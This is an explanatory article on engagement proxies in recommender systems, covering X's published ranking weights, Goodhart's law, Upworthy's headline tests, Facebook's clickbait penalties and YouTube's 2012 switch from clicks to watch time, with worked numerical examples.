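# Engagement proxies in recommender systems: from clicks to watch time to survey-adjusted value

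## What is an engagement proxy, and why do platforms rank by one?

An engagement proxy is a record of something users do, such as clicking on a video or watching it for six minutes, that an online platform uses as a substitute for how much the video was worth to them. YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) hold far more material than anyone could look through, so each runs a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a user sees by predicting how that user will behave. Ranking items requires a number for each one, and because platforms cannot measure worth directly, they calculate that number from proxies.

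The older alternative was to show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper came out of a daylong workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and most of the terms used below come from it. Some of its findings rest on published or leaked documents, and others only on what participants reported about their own companies.

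### How a feed is built

X is a convenient example because it has published its ranking code. X (2026) says its "For You" feed mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from everywhere else and ranks them all with one model. Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian trade press article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that on 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it uses in production.

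When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while others select a small number from the millions of posts elsewhere on X. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. The system keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The extra 15 allow for posts removed by safety checks, which run after the ranking.

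Next comes prediction. For every candidate, the model estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author, report it, and so on through a long list of actions. The system then combines the estimates in a value function, the formula that turns many predictions into one number:

score(viewer, post) = Σ wₐ × P(viewer takes action a on post)

Here P is the predicted probability of an action, and wₐ is the weight X's engineers give it. The table below compares some of the August weights with those in a release from shortly after 24 November 2026. The newer figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by one user, Mick.

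| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Reply, when viewer and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
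| Report | −234 | −234 |

These weights multiply probabilities, not counts of what other users have already done. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would have almost no effect on the total. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day.

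As an invented example, suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 3% chance of liking a post, 5% of clicking, 0.05% of copying the link, 0.04% of marking it "not interested" and 0.001% of reporting it. Multiplying each by its latest weight gives 0.0212, 0.0137, 0.0100, −0.0223 and −0.0023, which add up to a score of about 0.020. If the chance of "not interested" rises by 0.04 percentage points, to 0.08%, the score falls just below zero.

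In the last step, the system sorts posts by score, with some corrections. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. The system multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and a final pass separates posts that are too similar. These corrections take the whole feed into account, which a formula that scores posts one at a time cannot do.

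### Why the formula has no term for value

The sum has no term for what the post was worth to the user, partly because the platform cannot observe it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The platform records the like but cannot tell whether it was for the event, the artist or the dress. Users may also discover a post's worth only long after the platform has chosen what to show them next. A viewer finds out whether a tutorial on fixing a dripping tap was any good only after trying the repair, and may never learn that a piece of health advice was wrong.

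Of the measures a platform can collect, four kinds matter most here. Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action a user takes on an item: a click, a like, a comment, or a continuous quantity such as time spent watching. Retention measures users' active choice to use the platform, counted in monthly or daily active users or in sessions, so it doesn't directly score any single post. In an item-level survey, the platform asks a user about a specific item, for example whether it was worth their time. A quality score, such as one for toxicity or spam, is the same for an item no matter who views it, and a higher score is clearly better or clearly worse. Some quality scores come from paid raters, and others come from trained classifiers or fixed rules.

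By these definitions, X's formula includes signals other than engagement. It subtracts the predicted use of "see less like this", mute, block and report, which Cunningham and colleagues class separately as user controls because people use them to steer or restrict the feed.

Most large platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly because engagement data is plentiful. Every session produces clicks and viewing times for nearly every item on the screen, whereas a survey reaches a small fraction of users and impressions (an impression is one showing of one item). A platform that wants to rank by survey answers must therefore predict the ones it never collected. But a small minority of users often produces most of the engagement, and surveying a random sample of users avoids that skew.

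The other reason is commercial, and the evidence for it is good. Several platforms have kept groups of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and they reported at the workshop that time spent and retention were substantially lower in those groups. Publicly available data are consistent with this. When Facebook and Instagram ran such an experiment in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

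These experiments compare the full production ranking, including its quality terms and other additions, with a nearly chronological feed, so they do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement. They also do not show whether the extra time was well spent. But they do give a company reason to expect that people would spend less time on its platform if it gave up engagement ranking altogether.

### Four things "the objective" can mean

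Critics often say that a platform "maximises engagement", and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a measure can serve as the objective at four levels. Cunningham and colleagues describe these levels as follows.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Targets for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
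| Holdout goal | A team's work over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who did not get its changes | Differences in impressions, daily users, quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after 1 to 2 weeks | Differences in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Ranking weight | The order of items in one feed | Predicted click, predicted quality |

In the August code, X gives replies between people who follow each other a weight of 20 by adding 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5. This is a decision at the bottom level. A company following the usual practice would release such a change if a two-week test looked good. Months later, it would judge the responsible team against a holdout, a random group of users to whom it doesn't give the change so that it can measure the lasting effect. It would report daily users to its investors. The company could pursue retention at the top level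 while the formula at the bottom contained only predicted clicks and replies.

Each level is therefore a weak proxy for the one above it. A full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms and modifications. Finding the weights that maximise long-term retention would take many large, slow experiments, so platforms try only a small part of the possible range. They can also estimate weights from ordinary usage records. These estimates are more precise, but users who comment a lot differ from users who do not in ways unrelated to the comments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the industry has no agreed best practice.

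### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In recommender systems, the law covers two separate processes that need different remedies.

Selecting the items with the highest proxy scores tends to overestimate their value, even if nobody games the proxy. Suppose a proxy equals an item's value plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same spread. An item that scores four points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only two points above average in value, and the rest is error. This gap grows in absolute terms as the proxy score rises, and a feed that fills 35 places from a few thousand candidates selects items with high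 scores. In this mild case, the top item is still a better choice than a random one. The damage is worse when some feature of an item raises the proxy and lowers the value, as with clickbait, a headline or thumbnail that wins clicks by withholding or exaggerating what follows. Selecting heavily on clicks then favours items with that feature.

An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, fits this pattern. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, users were less likely than average to call a post "good for the world" and more likely to call it "bad for the world". Users rated whether a post was good for the world, not whether it benefited them, so their answers are also only a proxy for value. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because by 2020 publishers had spent years studying Facebook's ranking.

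The other process is adaptation, in which creators who know or guess what a platform counts make more of it, changing the stock of content. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. Their main tactic was to copy and republish posts that had already drawn high engagement.

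X's recent code releases show the same contest. The company has added labels for posts that try to bait people into replying, sharing or clicking, and says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick, who compiles the thread by reading every release with the AI model Claude, could not confirm that the last setting needed for this is turned on. The thread ends with a long list of what the formula favours and penalises, which is in effect a guide for people who post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* raised the risk that an earlier release of the code could be used this way, and noted that platforms change their weights often. X, for example, has raised the penalty on "not interested" four times since August.

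Selection is also easier for the platform to detect than adaptation. Selection would keep picking the wrong items from the existing stock even if creators made nothing new, and a good experiment on viewers could detect it. Adaptation takes longer than a two-week launch test. Even a long holdout can miss it, because users inside and outside the holdout draw on the same pool of videos, made by creators responding to the same incentives. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that the chronological experiments measured effects on viewers but not on producers.

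### Four invented videos

The table below describes four invented videos, which we can use to compare proxies. Click probability is the chance that a user who sees the thumbnail clicks on it. The next column gives the average minutes watched by those who click, and the last gives the share of viewers who would rate the video four or five stars out of five.

| Video | Click probability | Minutes watched if clicked | Viewers rating it 4 or 5 stars |
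|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading thumbnail | 0.12 | 0.5 | 5% |
| B: tutorial | 0.05 | 6 | 80% |
| C: long drama compilation | 0.06 | 12 | 30% |
| D: false health video that its viewers love | 0.04 | 8 | 90% |

The numbers show what can happen under a given proxy, but not how often it happens, because real platforms hold videos of every type in proportions that outsiders don't know.

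## Why did ranking by clicks produce clickbait, and how did Facebook try to demote it?

Ranking the four invented videos by click probability puts them in the order A, C, B, D. Out of 1,000 showings, A, which has the misleading thumbnail, gets 120 clicks, but only 6 of those viewers would give it four or five stars. B, the tutorial, gets 50 clicks, and 40 of those viewers would give it four or five stars. A system that predicted every click correctly would still put A first, because people click on A more than twice as often as on B.

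Ranking by clicks produced clickbait because users decide whether to click after seeing only a title and a picture, so a click measures how appealing those are. The video itself cannot affect that click. It may affect whether the user clicks on the same creator's next video, but someone who scrolls past hundreds of creators will often forget which one let them down.

Upworthy, an American website that repackaged articles and videos about social issues, measured how much a headline can affect clicks. From 2013 to 2015, it showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports one such test, for an article about gas drilling in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings. A headline that presented Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to "Catastrophic Gas Fracking" drew 34 from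 2,734, more than double the rate. Visitors saw only the headline and sometimes a picture before clicking, so the article itself could not have caused the difference.

Items that get more clicks are then shown more often, which brings them still more clicks. Suppose a platform first shows A and B equally often, then divides each later round of showings in proportion to the clicks in the previous round. The ratio of A's showings to B's grows by a factor of 0.12/0.05, or 2.4, each round, so A gets 71% of the showings in the second round, 85% in the third and 93% in the fourth. Two Facebook employees, El-Arini and Tang (2014), described a loop of this kind on their platform in *News Feed FYI*: clickbait posts got a lot of clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher.

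The loop can also narrow the range of what spreads. In *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2024) simulated a social network whose members passed on headlines at rates estimated from Upworthy's data. They then added a tester who kept adjusting headlines to win more clicks and found, in what they call a preliminary result, that the headlines in circulation became more alike because the tester built on whatever features did well early and neglected the rest.

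### YouTube's reply girls

YouTube ranked search results and suggestions by clicks until 2012, when it switched to watch time. It then admitted that it had designed them to drive views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged. It cited "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

This presumably referred to the "reply girls", roughly a dozen women who from the summer of 2011 posted short video responses to popular videos. They copied a popular video's tags so that YouTube would list theirs beside it as related, and used a picture of themselves in a low-cut top as the thumbnail. According to The Daily Dot, an internet culture news site, the channel "thereplygirl" collected 12 million views in its first seven months or so, and another, "MeganSpeaks", collected 36 million. Views brought advertising money, and other YouTubers guessed that Megan Lee Heart,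 the most successful of the women, was making between $10,000 and $40,000 a month at the peak.

In March 2012, after a month of protest from other users, YouTube changed its recommendations to demote these videos. *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay* (Eördögh, 2012) reported that by May they were climbing again, with heavier manipulation of tags. Heart uploaded 19 videos in 24 hours to a new channel, which reached 766,000 views in little more than a week. Tags made a video a candidate for recommendation and the thumbnail drew the click, so changing how YouTube valued clicks addressed only half of the method. In September 2013 YouTube abolished video responses, which users had long exploited for views, as The Daily Dot noted.

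Misleading thumbnails were also a problem on YouTube. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director there, described to WNYC Studios a video whose thumbnail showed a boxer being knocked out, although the video contained only a person talking about the fight. Goodrow compared ranking by clicks to a camera shop that recommends whatever most customers buy. He said the shop would do better to ask customers afterwards how much they liked the camera.

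### Upworthy and the curiosity gap

On Facebook the bait was usually a headline. A "curiosity gap" headline gives readers enough information to interest them but leaves out what would satisfy their curiosity. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, trace the idea to psychological research in which people were most curious about a trivia question when they were about half sure of the answer. They also describe one of Upworthy's first successes, a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Upworthy changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views.

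Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley started Upworthy in March 2012. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, the site had about 10 million visitors a month after one year and more than 30 million by July 2013. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the site chose its headlines. Writers drafted several combinations of headline and picture for each article, and the website showed each visitor one at random. Editors watched the clicks, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and usually published the winner. If no version satisfied them, they wrote new ones and tested again. The archive holds 32,487 of these tests, with more than 538 million showings and an average click rate of about 1.5%.

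Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used 8,977 comparisons from the archive to measure how vagueness affects clicks. They scored each headline from 0 to 5 by the average concreteness of its words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62, and names of people and places count as 5. Their model predicts that among very vague headlines, a more concrete one gets a higher click rate (0.91% against 0.86%), while among very concrete headlines, a vaguer one does (1.17% against 1.06%). About 9% of the tests fell in the range where more concreteness increased clicks, 51% in the range where it reduced them, and 40% in the range where it made no reliable difference.

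So withholding information won clicks in about half of the tests, but only up to a point, and the gain was small compared with the doubling in the Yoko Ono example. Something other than vagueness must account for most of the difference between good and bad headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine results from earlier experiments. Curiosity headlines did worse than informative ones in three and better in two, and there was no clear difference in the other four. Banerjee and Urminsky, in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, found that wording affects clicks in Upworthy's tests, but that previous research was little help in predicting whether a given wording would raise or lower them. Even a language model that Ye and colleagues trained on the tests in 2024 picked the winning headline only 47% of the time. Upworthy did not need to know in advance what people would click on, because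 it could try several headlines and keep the best.

The data have two limitations. The visitors were already on Upworthy's site, so they may have liked this style more than the average Facebook user did. Matias and colleagues also found that a fault had spoiled the randomisation between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, and they marked the affected tests so that researchers could exclude them.

### Why did Upworthy's traffic collapse?

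Upworthy told NPR that its audience peaked at 87 million monthly visitors, then fell to 68 million in December 2013 and 49 million in January 2014. NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017) reported that it was about 20 million by November 2014.

Many people blamed Upworthy's decline on a change that Facebook made in December 2013 to favour higher-quality articles. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* pointed out that similar sites had also peaked in November and declined in December. HuffPost replied that other viral sites had grown while Upworthy shrank. People at Upworthy also doubted that the change alone explained the decline. Amy O'Leary, who ran its editorial side, told Fortune (2015) that she did not know whether one change was responsible, and Pariser told NPR that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content over other people's. Pariser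 also conceded that some of Upworthy's headlines were clickbait, and called one about a speech whose fifth sentence "blew my mind" bad and misleading.

Figures from the measurement firm comScore, reported in Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*, suggest that several sites lost traffic for the same reason. Between November 2013 and January 2014, traffic fell by 51% at Upworthy, 47% at Elite Daily, 22% at Vice and 16% at Huffington Post. A change at Facebook would explain why several sites that depended on it fell together, but not why some others grew. Upworthy's drop came seven months before Facebook announced its first penalty aimed specifically at clickbait, so it is not evidence that the penalty worked.

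### August 2014: what readers did after the click

Facebook justified that penalty with a survey. El-Arini and Tang reported that 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before they had to click. They did not say how many people Facebook had asked or how it had worded the question. Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, later asked whether Facebook should go by what people do or by what they say they want. The survey answers contradict the clicks less than they seem to, because a user clicks without knowing what is behind the headline and can consistently wish afterwards that it had been more informative.

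Facebook looked for the same disappointment in people's behaviour, and used two measures of it in the ranking rather than the survey answers themselves. One was whether people who clicked on a link tended to spend time away from Facebook or came straight back. The other was the ratio of clicks to discussion. If many people clicked on a link but few of them liked, commented on or shared it, Facebook took this as a sign that they had not found anything valuable.

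In the same announcement, Facebook said it would favour links in its standard format, which can display the beginning of the article, over links that publishers put in photo captions. This remedy gave people more information before they clicked, instead of trying to correct for badly informed clicks afterwards.

Digiday, a trade publication, objected that the time measure would hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. It cited Quartz, whose stories typically ran to about 400 words, and For the Win, a *USA Today* site that aimed for 300 or fewer. The Onion had just published a piece of 153 words. A satisfied reader who finishes such an article in under a minute and returns to Facebook could look like someone tricked by clickbait.

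Tony Haile, the chief executive of Chartbeat, a firm that measures reading time for publishers, thought the worry was overdone. In Chartbeat's *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes*, he wrote that most page views get less than 15 seconds of attention. Facebook was looking for people who came "straight back", so its threshold was probably low, and a short article that matched its headline would keep readers long enough to pass it. Even the Onion piece takes 38 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute.

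Haile's reply is convincing for honest short articles, but it depends on a guess about the threshold, and a low threshold is easier for every publisher to clear. Viewers of video A stay for half a minute on average. A publisher with a curiosity headline could pass by putting the answer at the end of the article, or by choosing material long and absorbing enough to hold people. Upworthy was already choosing such material. It told Digiday that its visitors spent well over 100 million "attention minutes" a month on its stories, and that it welcomed Facebook's interest in time.

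The ratio of clicks to discussion had a similar weakness, because a story that makes people angry or tearful gets comments even if its headline is vague. In *Diving Deep into Clickbaits*, Rony, Hassan and Yousuf (2017) compared clickbait with other posts by American media organisations and found that clickbait drew more reactions, comments and shares on average, except among broadcasters. They had no data on clicks, so they could not calculate Facebook's ratio. Still, a lack of discussion seems unlikely to identify most clickbait.

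Both measures therefore penalised headlines that led to disappointing articles. They did little against headlines that withheld information if the article was good enough to keep people reading or talking.

### August 2016: a filter for phrases

In 2016 Facebook said that its 2014 change had helped, but that "we're still seeing Pages rely on clickbait headlines" (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*). A Page is the Facebook account of a publisher, business or public figure. Ingram counted the 2016 measure as the fourth or fifth in two years to try to reduce clickbait.

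Rony and colleagues collected 1.67 million Facebook posts by 153 American media organisations from 2014 to 2016, and ran the headlines through a classifier they had built. It marked 34% of the posts from mainstream organisations as clickbait, and 39% of those from sites known for conspiracy theories, junk science, satire or clickbait itself. The rate was 24% for newspapers and 48% for broadcasters. Entertainment channels such as MTV and VH1 largely accounted for the broadcasters' higher rate. The classifier used only the wording of headlines, so some of the posts it marked as clickbait linked to good articles.

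Facebook's new method also relied on the wording of headlines. Its staff categorised tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait by considering whether they withheld information readers needed to understand what the article was about, and whether they exaggerated the article in a way that created misleading expectations. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds information, while "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates. A system then identified phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines but absent from others, much as an email spam filter does.

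Peysakhovich and Hendrix gave no formula, but a simple filter of the kind used for spam would compare how often a phrase occurs in clickbait headlines and in other headlines. Suppose "what happens next" appeared in 300 of 10,000 clickbait headlines and in 3 of 10,000 others. Finding it in a new headline would multiply the odds that the headline was clickbait by 100. The filter would do the same for every other phrase in its list and combine the results. Unlike the 2014 measures, it needs no clicks or reading times, so it can classify a post before anyone has seen it.

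Facebook placed links from a Page or web domain lower in the feed if that source consistently posted clickbait. It lifted the penalty when the Page stopped.

Publishers could get around the filter in several ways. They could use wording it had not been trained to detect, or mix enough plain headlines with the bait that their Page no longer counted as a consistent offender. In its announcement, Facebook referred to headlines and link titles, so publishers could also move the bait to the status message, the text they write above the link. Rony and colleagues counted more than 400,000 posts with a clickbait message above a link whose own headline was plain. These posts date from 2014 to 2016, so most came before the filter, and publishers were already using this method when it was introduced.

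The filter could also demote decent articles. Rony and colleagues cite "The Top 10 Mistakes Of Entrepreneurs", which has a classic clickbait headline but, in their view, reasonably decent contents. A reader who clicked on it would probably have stayed, and the article would have passed Facebook's 2014 tests, but a filter that learned only from wording might well have demoted it.

### May 2017: two scores for every post

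Facebook addressed some of these weaknesses the following year, when it announced that it would judge individual posts as well as Pages and domains (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017, *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*). Publishers could no longer protect a few clickbait posts by hiding them among many plain ones.

Facebook also began to score withholding and exaggeration separately, after finding that it could detect both more accurately that way. The two kinds of headline share little vocabulary. "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" withholds the one thing the reader wants to know, while a headline announcing that ginger tea is the secret of everlasting youth withholds nothing but makes an absurd claim. Separate labels let a classifier learn the signs of each fault instead of only what the two have in common, so a headline with one fault no longer gets a better score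 for lacking the other. Facebook's staff labelled hundreds of thousands of headlines for this work, about ten times as many as in 2016.

The third change was to test the method in more languages. A phrase list works only in the language it was built for, so clickbait in other languages could pass the filter unchanged. Facebook expanded slowly, adding Romanian, Turkish, Russian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and Hindi in July 2018, and Indonesian and Bengali that December.

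Even in the languages Facebook covered, publishers could still put the bait in the picture or make a false claim in sober wording. Nieman Lab noted that both the 2016 and the 2017 filters worked partly from lists of phrases. A headline saying that ginger tea cures arthritis withholds nothing and contains no "WOW!", so a filter that relied on sensational language could easily miss it. It could just as easily miss Video D in the invented table, the false health video that its viewers love, if the video had a plain title.

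### Did publishers post less clickbait?

None of the three announcements gives a figure for how far clickbait fell. The best available measurements come from Germany, where a classifier trained on human ratings estimated the average probability that a Facebook post by one of 37 newspapers was clickbait. This average rose from around 5% in 2013 to about 7% towards the end of 2016. Facebook's August 2014 change had no detectable effect on the trend. The trend turned downward after August 2016, but clickbait remained more common than before the first change through mid-2017, when the data end.

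This pattern fits what publishers could do about each rule. An editor could check a headline against the 2016 criteria before posting it, but could only guess how long readers would have to stay away from Facebook to satisfy the 2014 rule. The evidence is far from conclusive, though, because these newspapers used little clickbait to begin with and there was no comparison group of Facebook publishers unaffected by the changes. The figures also cover only what newspapers posted, not how the penalty affected users. Facebook examined the effect on users with a long holdout that removed the penalty.

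The earlier changes may have done more to promote good articles than to reduce clickbait. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) studied German newspapers after the changes of December 2013 and August 2014, using their print editions to estimate what they would have posted otherwise. They found that the newspapers posted about 30% more news on substantive political issues. A newspaper can post more of these stories without posting less clickbait, so the increase is consistent with the changes having no visible effect on clickbait before 2016.

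## What changed when YouTube ranked by watch time?

In 2012, YouTube switched from rewarding clicks in its ranking to rewarding watch time, the minutes a user spends watching a video or a run of videos. Someone who opens a video, sees that the thumbnail was misleading and leaves after five seconds adds a click but hardly any minutes. Ranking by watch time therefore removes most of the reward for clickbait and, unlike Facebook's approach of penalising it, doesn't require anyone to define clickbait or list its phrases.

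### The switch, March to October 2012

Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. The team was then using machine learning to maximise clicks, and views had soared, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). When the engineers studied user behaviour, they found people hopping quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones.

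That September, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, other things being equal, the company should aim to increase watch time. He needed six months to win the argument. The investor John Doerr tells this story in his book *Measure What Matters*, and the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* retells it.

YouTube announced the switch to creators in March 2012 in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*. It compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. YouTube would still consider clicks, but it would now give more weight to watch time when choosing which videos to suggest beside the player and on the home page. The change took effect on 15 March. On 12 October, YouTube announced that it was extending the change to search results and summed up its experiments as "less clicking,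 more watching."

YouTube gave its fullest explanation in August, between the two changes. It argued that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and that more viewing brings in more revenue. It noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had a lot of room to grow. It also said it was now choosing suggestions to increase the time a viewer would spend on the next video and those after it.

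Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that "everyone was about to go into therapy." Creators phoned to say something on the site was broken. One, who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow described as misleading, could no longer pay the mortgage. The number of people visiting the site had not changed. Views should fall if the change worked, because a user who finds the right video at the first attempt clicks once instead of four times. But they would also fall if the system suggested longer videos, since people have time for fewer of them.

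### Did people watch for longer?

Reports disagree about how much the average view then lengthened. Business Insider, citing Adweek, wrote that it had grown from one minute to four in the year to May 2012. MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), summarising an Ad Age report from that May, said that it had grown by one minute, to four. Softpedia (2012), writing the day after the Ad Age report, gave the underlying numbers as 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 in the latest month.

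The average therefore rose from about three minutes to about four. Somebody probably misread "by a minute" as "from a minute". Figures from Comscore (2012) also support an average of four minutes. In April 2012 it counted 157.7 million American viewers of Google's video sites, where almost all the traffic was on YouTube. They watched 17 billion videos and spent an average of 7.2 hours each, or 4.0 minutes per video. The trade press may also have been quoting Comscore's numbers, so this is stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for the measurement.

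Not all of that extra minute came from the March change. The average had already risen by 0.43 of the 0.99 minutes by January, and Softpedia noted that YouTube was also investing in longer, better-produced series.

Reports conflict on whether total viewing time rose. MediaPost reported that views had fallen 28% since December while minutes had grown 57%, to more than 61 billion in March. The 57% is presumably growth over a year, because the average view lengthened by only about 17% between January and the spring. Combined with the 28% fall in views, that would leave total viewing time down roughly 16% since the winter. Softpedia reported that total time was down, but YouTube said in August that viewing time across the site had increased "immediately".

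Comscore's monthly data give some support to YouTube's account. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* reported that the average American viewer watched 418 minutes a month in February 2012, 525 in July and 419 in September. Viewing per person rose for several months after the switch, then fell almost to its earlier level. YouTube could still have been right about the effect of its change, because an experiment that compares users with and without the new ranking can show a gain even while the site's total falls for other reasons, such as the season. YouTube did not publish the size of the gain.

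### Turning minutes into a score

To rank by watch time, YouTube needed to predict how many minutes a user would watch each time it showed them a video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube did this by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events such as clicks.

The ordinary form of the method is trained on past showings, each labeled as clicked or not clicked, and predicts the probability p that a new showing will be clicked. The odds of a click are p/(1 − p), so a 5% chance corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

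YouTube's engineers changed how much each past showing of a video counted in training. A showing without a click still counted once, but a showing with a click now counted in proportion to the time watched. If that time is measured in minutes, a click followed by six minutes of viewing counts as much as six showings without a click, and a click followed by half a minute counts as half of one.

To see what the model then learns, take N showings that look identical to it. Suppose k of them led to clicks, with T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes watched. The model must choose one value q for the whole group, and training picks the q that minimises

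loss = −(ΣTᵢ) log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

The quantity YouTube wants is the average watch time per showing, ΣTᵢ/N. The learned odds have the same numerator but a slightly smaller denominator, because they leave out the showings that led to clicks. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, set out the relation between the two:

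odds = (average watch time per showing) / (1 − click rate)

When the click rate is small, the divisor is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected minutes. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks of six minutes each. The learned odds are 300/950, or 0.316, and the true average is 300/1,000, or 0.30, so the estimate is about 5% too high. The model's q is 0.24, which is no longer the probability of a click or any other event, but the system uses only the odds.

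The error grows with the click rate, so the method slightly favours videos with tempting thumbnails. This makes no difference to the order of the four invented videos:

| Video | Click probability × minutes | Expected minutes per showing | Learned odds | Viewers rating it 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: long drama compilation | 0.06 × 12 | 0.72 | 0.766 | 30% |
| D: false health video that its viewers love | 0.04 × 8 | 0.32 | 0.333 | 90% |
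| B: tutorial | 0.05 × 6 | 0.30 | 0.316 | 80% |
| A: misleading thumbnail | 0.12 × 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.068 | 5% |

Video A, which ranked first by clicks, drops to last, as YouTube intended. Video C now leads because it is long and people leave it running. It satisfies 18 viewers per 1,000 showings, three times as many as A but fewer than half as many as the tutorial. The false health video rises from last place to second because its viewers believe it and watch most of it.

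### Longer videos, padding and long sessions

Creators began adjusting the length of their videos within months. In its August post, YouTube said it had heard from some who made videos shorter, hoping viewers would watch a larger share of each, and from others who made them longer to collect more minutes. It advised both groups to stop. Shortening videos would not help because YouTube ranked videos by minutes watched, not by the percentage of each video watched. Lengthening them might not help because viewers lose interest, as they do when a comedy sketch drags on.

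Despite YouTube's advice about lengthening, padding a video can raise its average watch time even when it drives viewers away. Suppose everyone who opens a six-minute tutorial watches it to the end. The creator adds a three-minute introduction, and a third of the viewers leave after one minute while the rest watch all nine. Average watch time rises from 6 to 6.3 minutes, so the padded version scores higher, although it has lost a third of its audience and wasted three minutes of everyone else's time. Padding lowers the average only if enough people leave early, and a creator can keep many of them watching by putting the useful part at the end.

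Very short videos lost the most from the change to watch time. Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) compared a 20-minute film based on the video game *Halo* with "Guy Runs Into Wall", a six-second clip with about 1.5 million more views, and predicted that the film would move well above the clip. Each click on the clip can add at most six seconds of watch time. If people watch half of the film on average, each click on it adds ten minutes, so the clip needs at least 100 times as many clicks per showing to match it.

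YouTube may have limited the advantage of longer videos at first. MediaPost reported that the company had tracked views only up to 30 seconds and now tracked them for two to three minutes. If the ranking used the same ceiling, a 20-minute video had no advantage over one that held people for three minutes until YouTube removed the limit.

Counting the time spent on later videos also rewards videos that lead to more viewing. Suppose people who watch the tutorial stay on YouTube for another two minutes on average before going to fix the tap, while those who watch the drama compilation watch another 12-minute episode. Expected minutes per showing become 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 for the tutorial and 0.06 × 24 = 1.44 for the drama, so the drama's lead grows from 2.4 times to 3.6 times. A video that solves the viewer's problem tends to end the session, which lowers its position in a ranking by session time.

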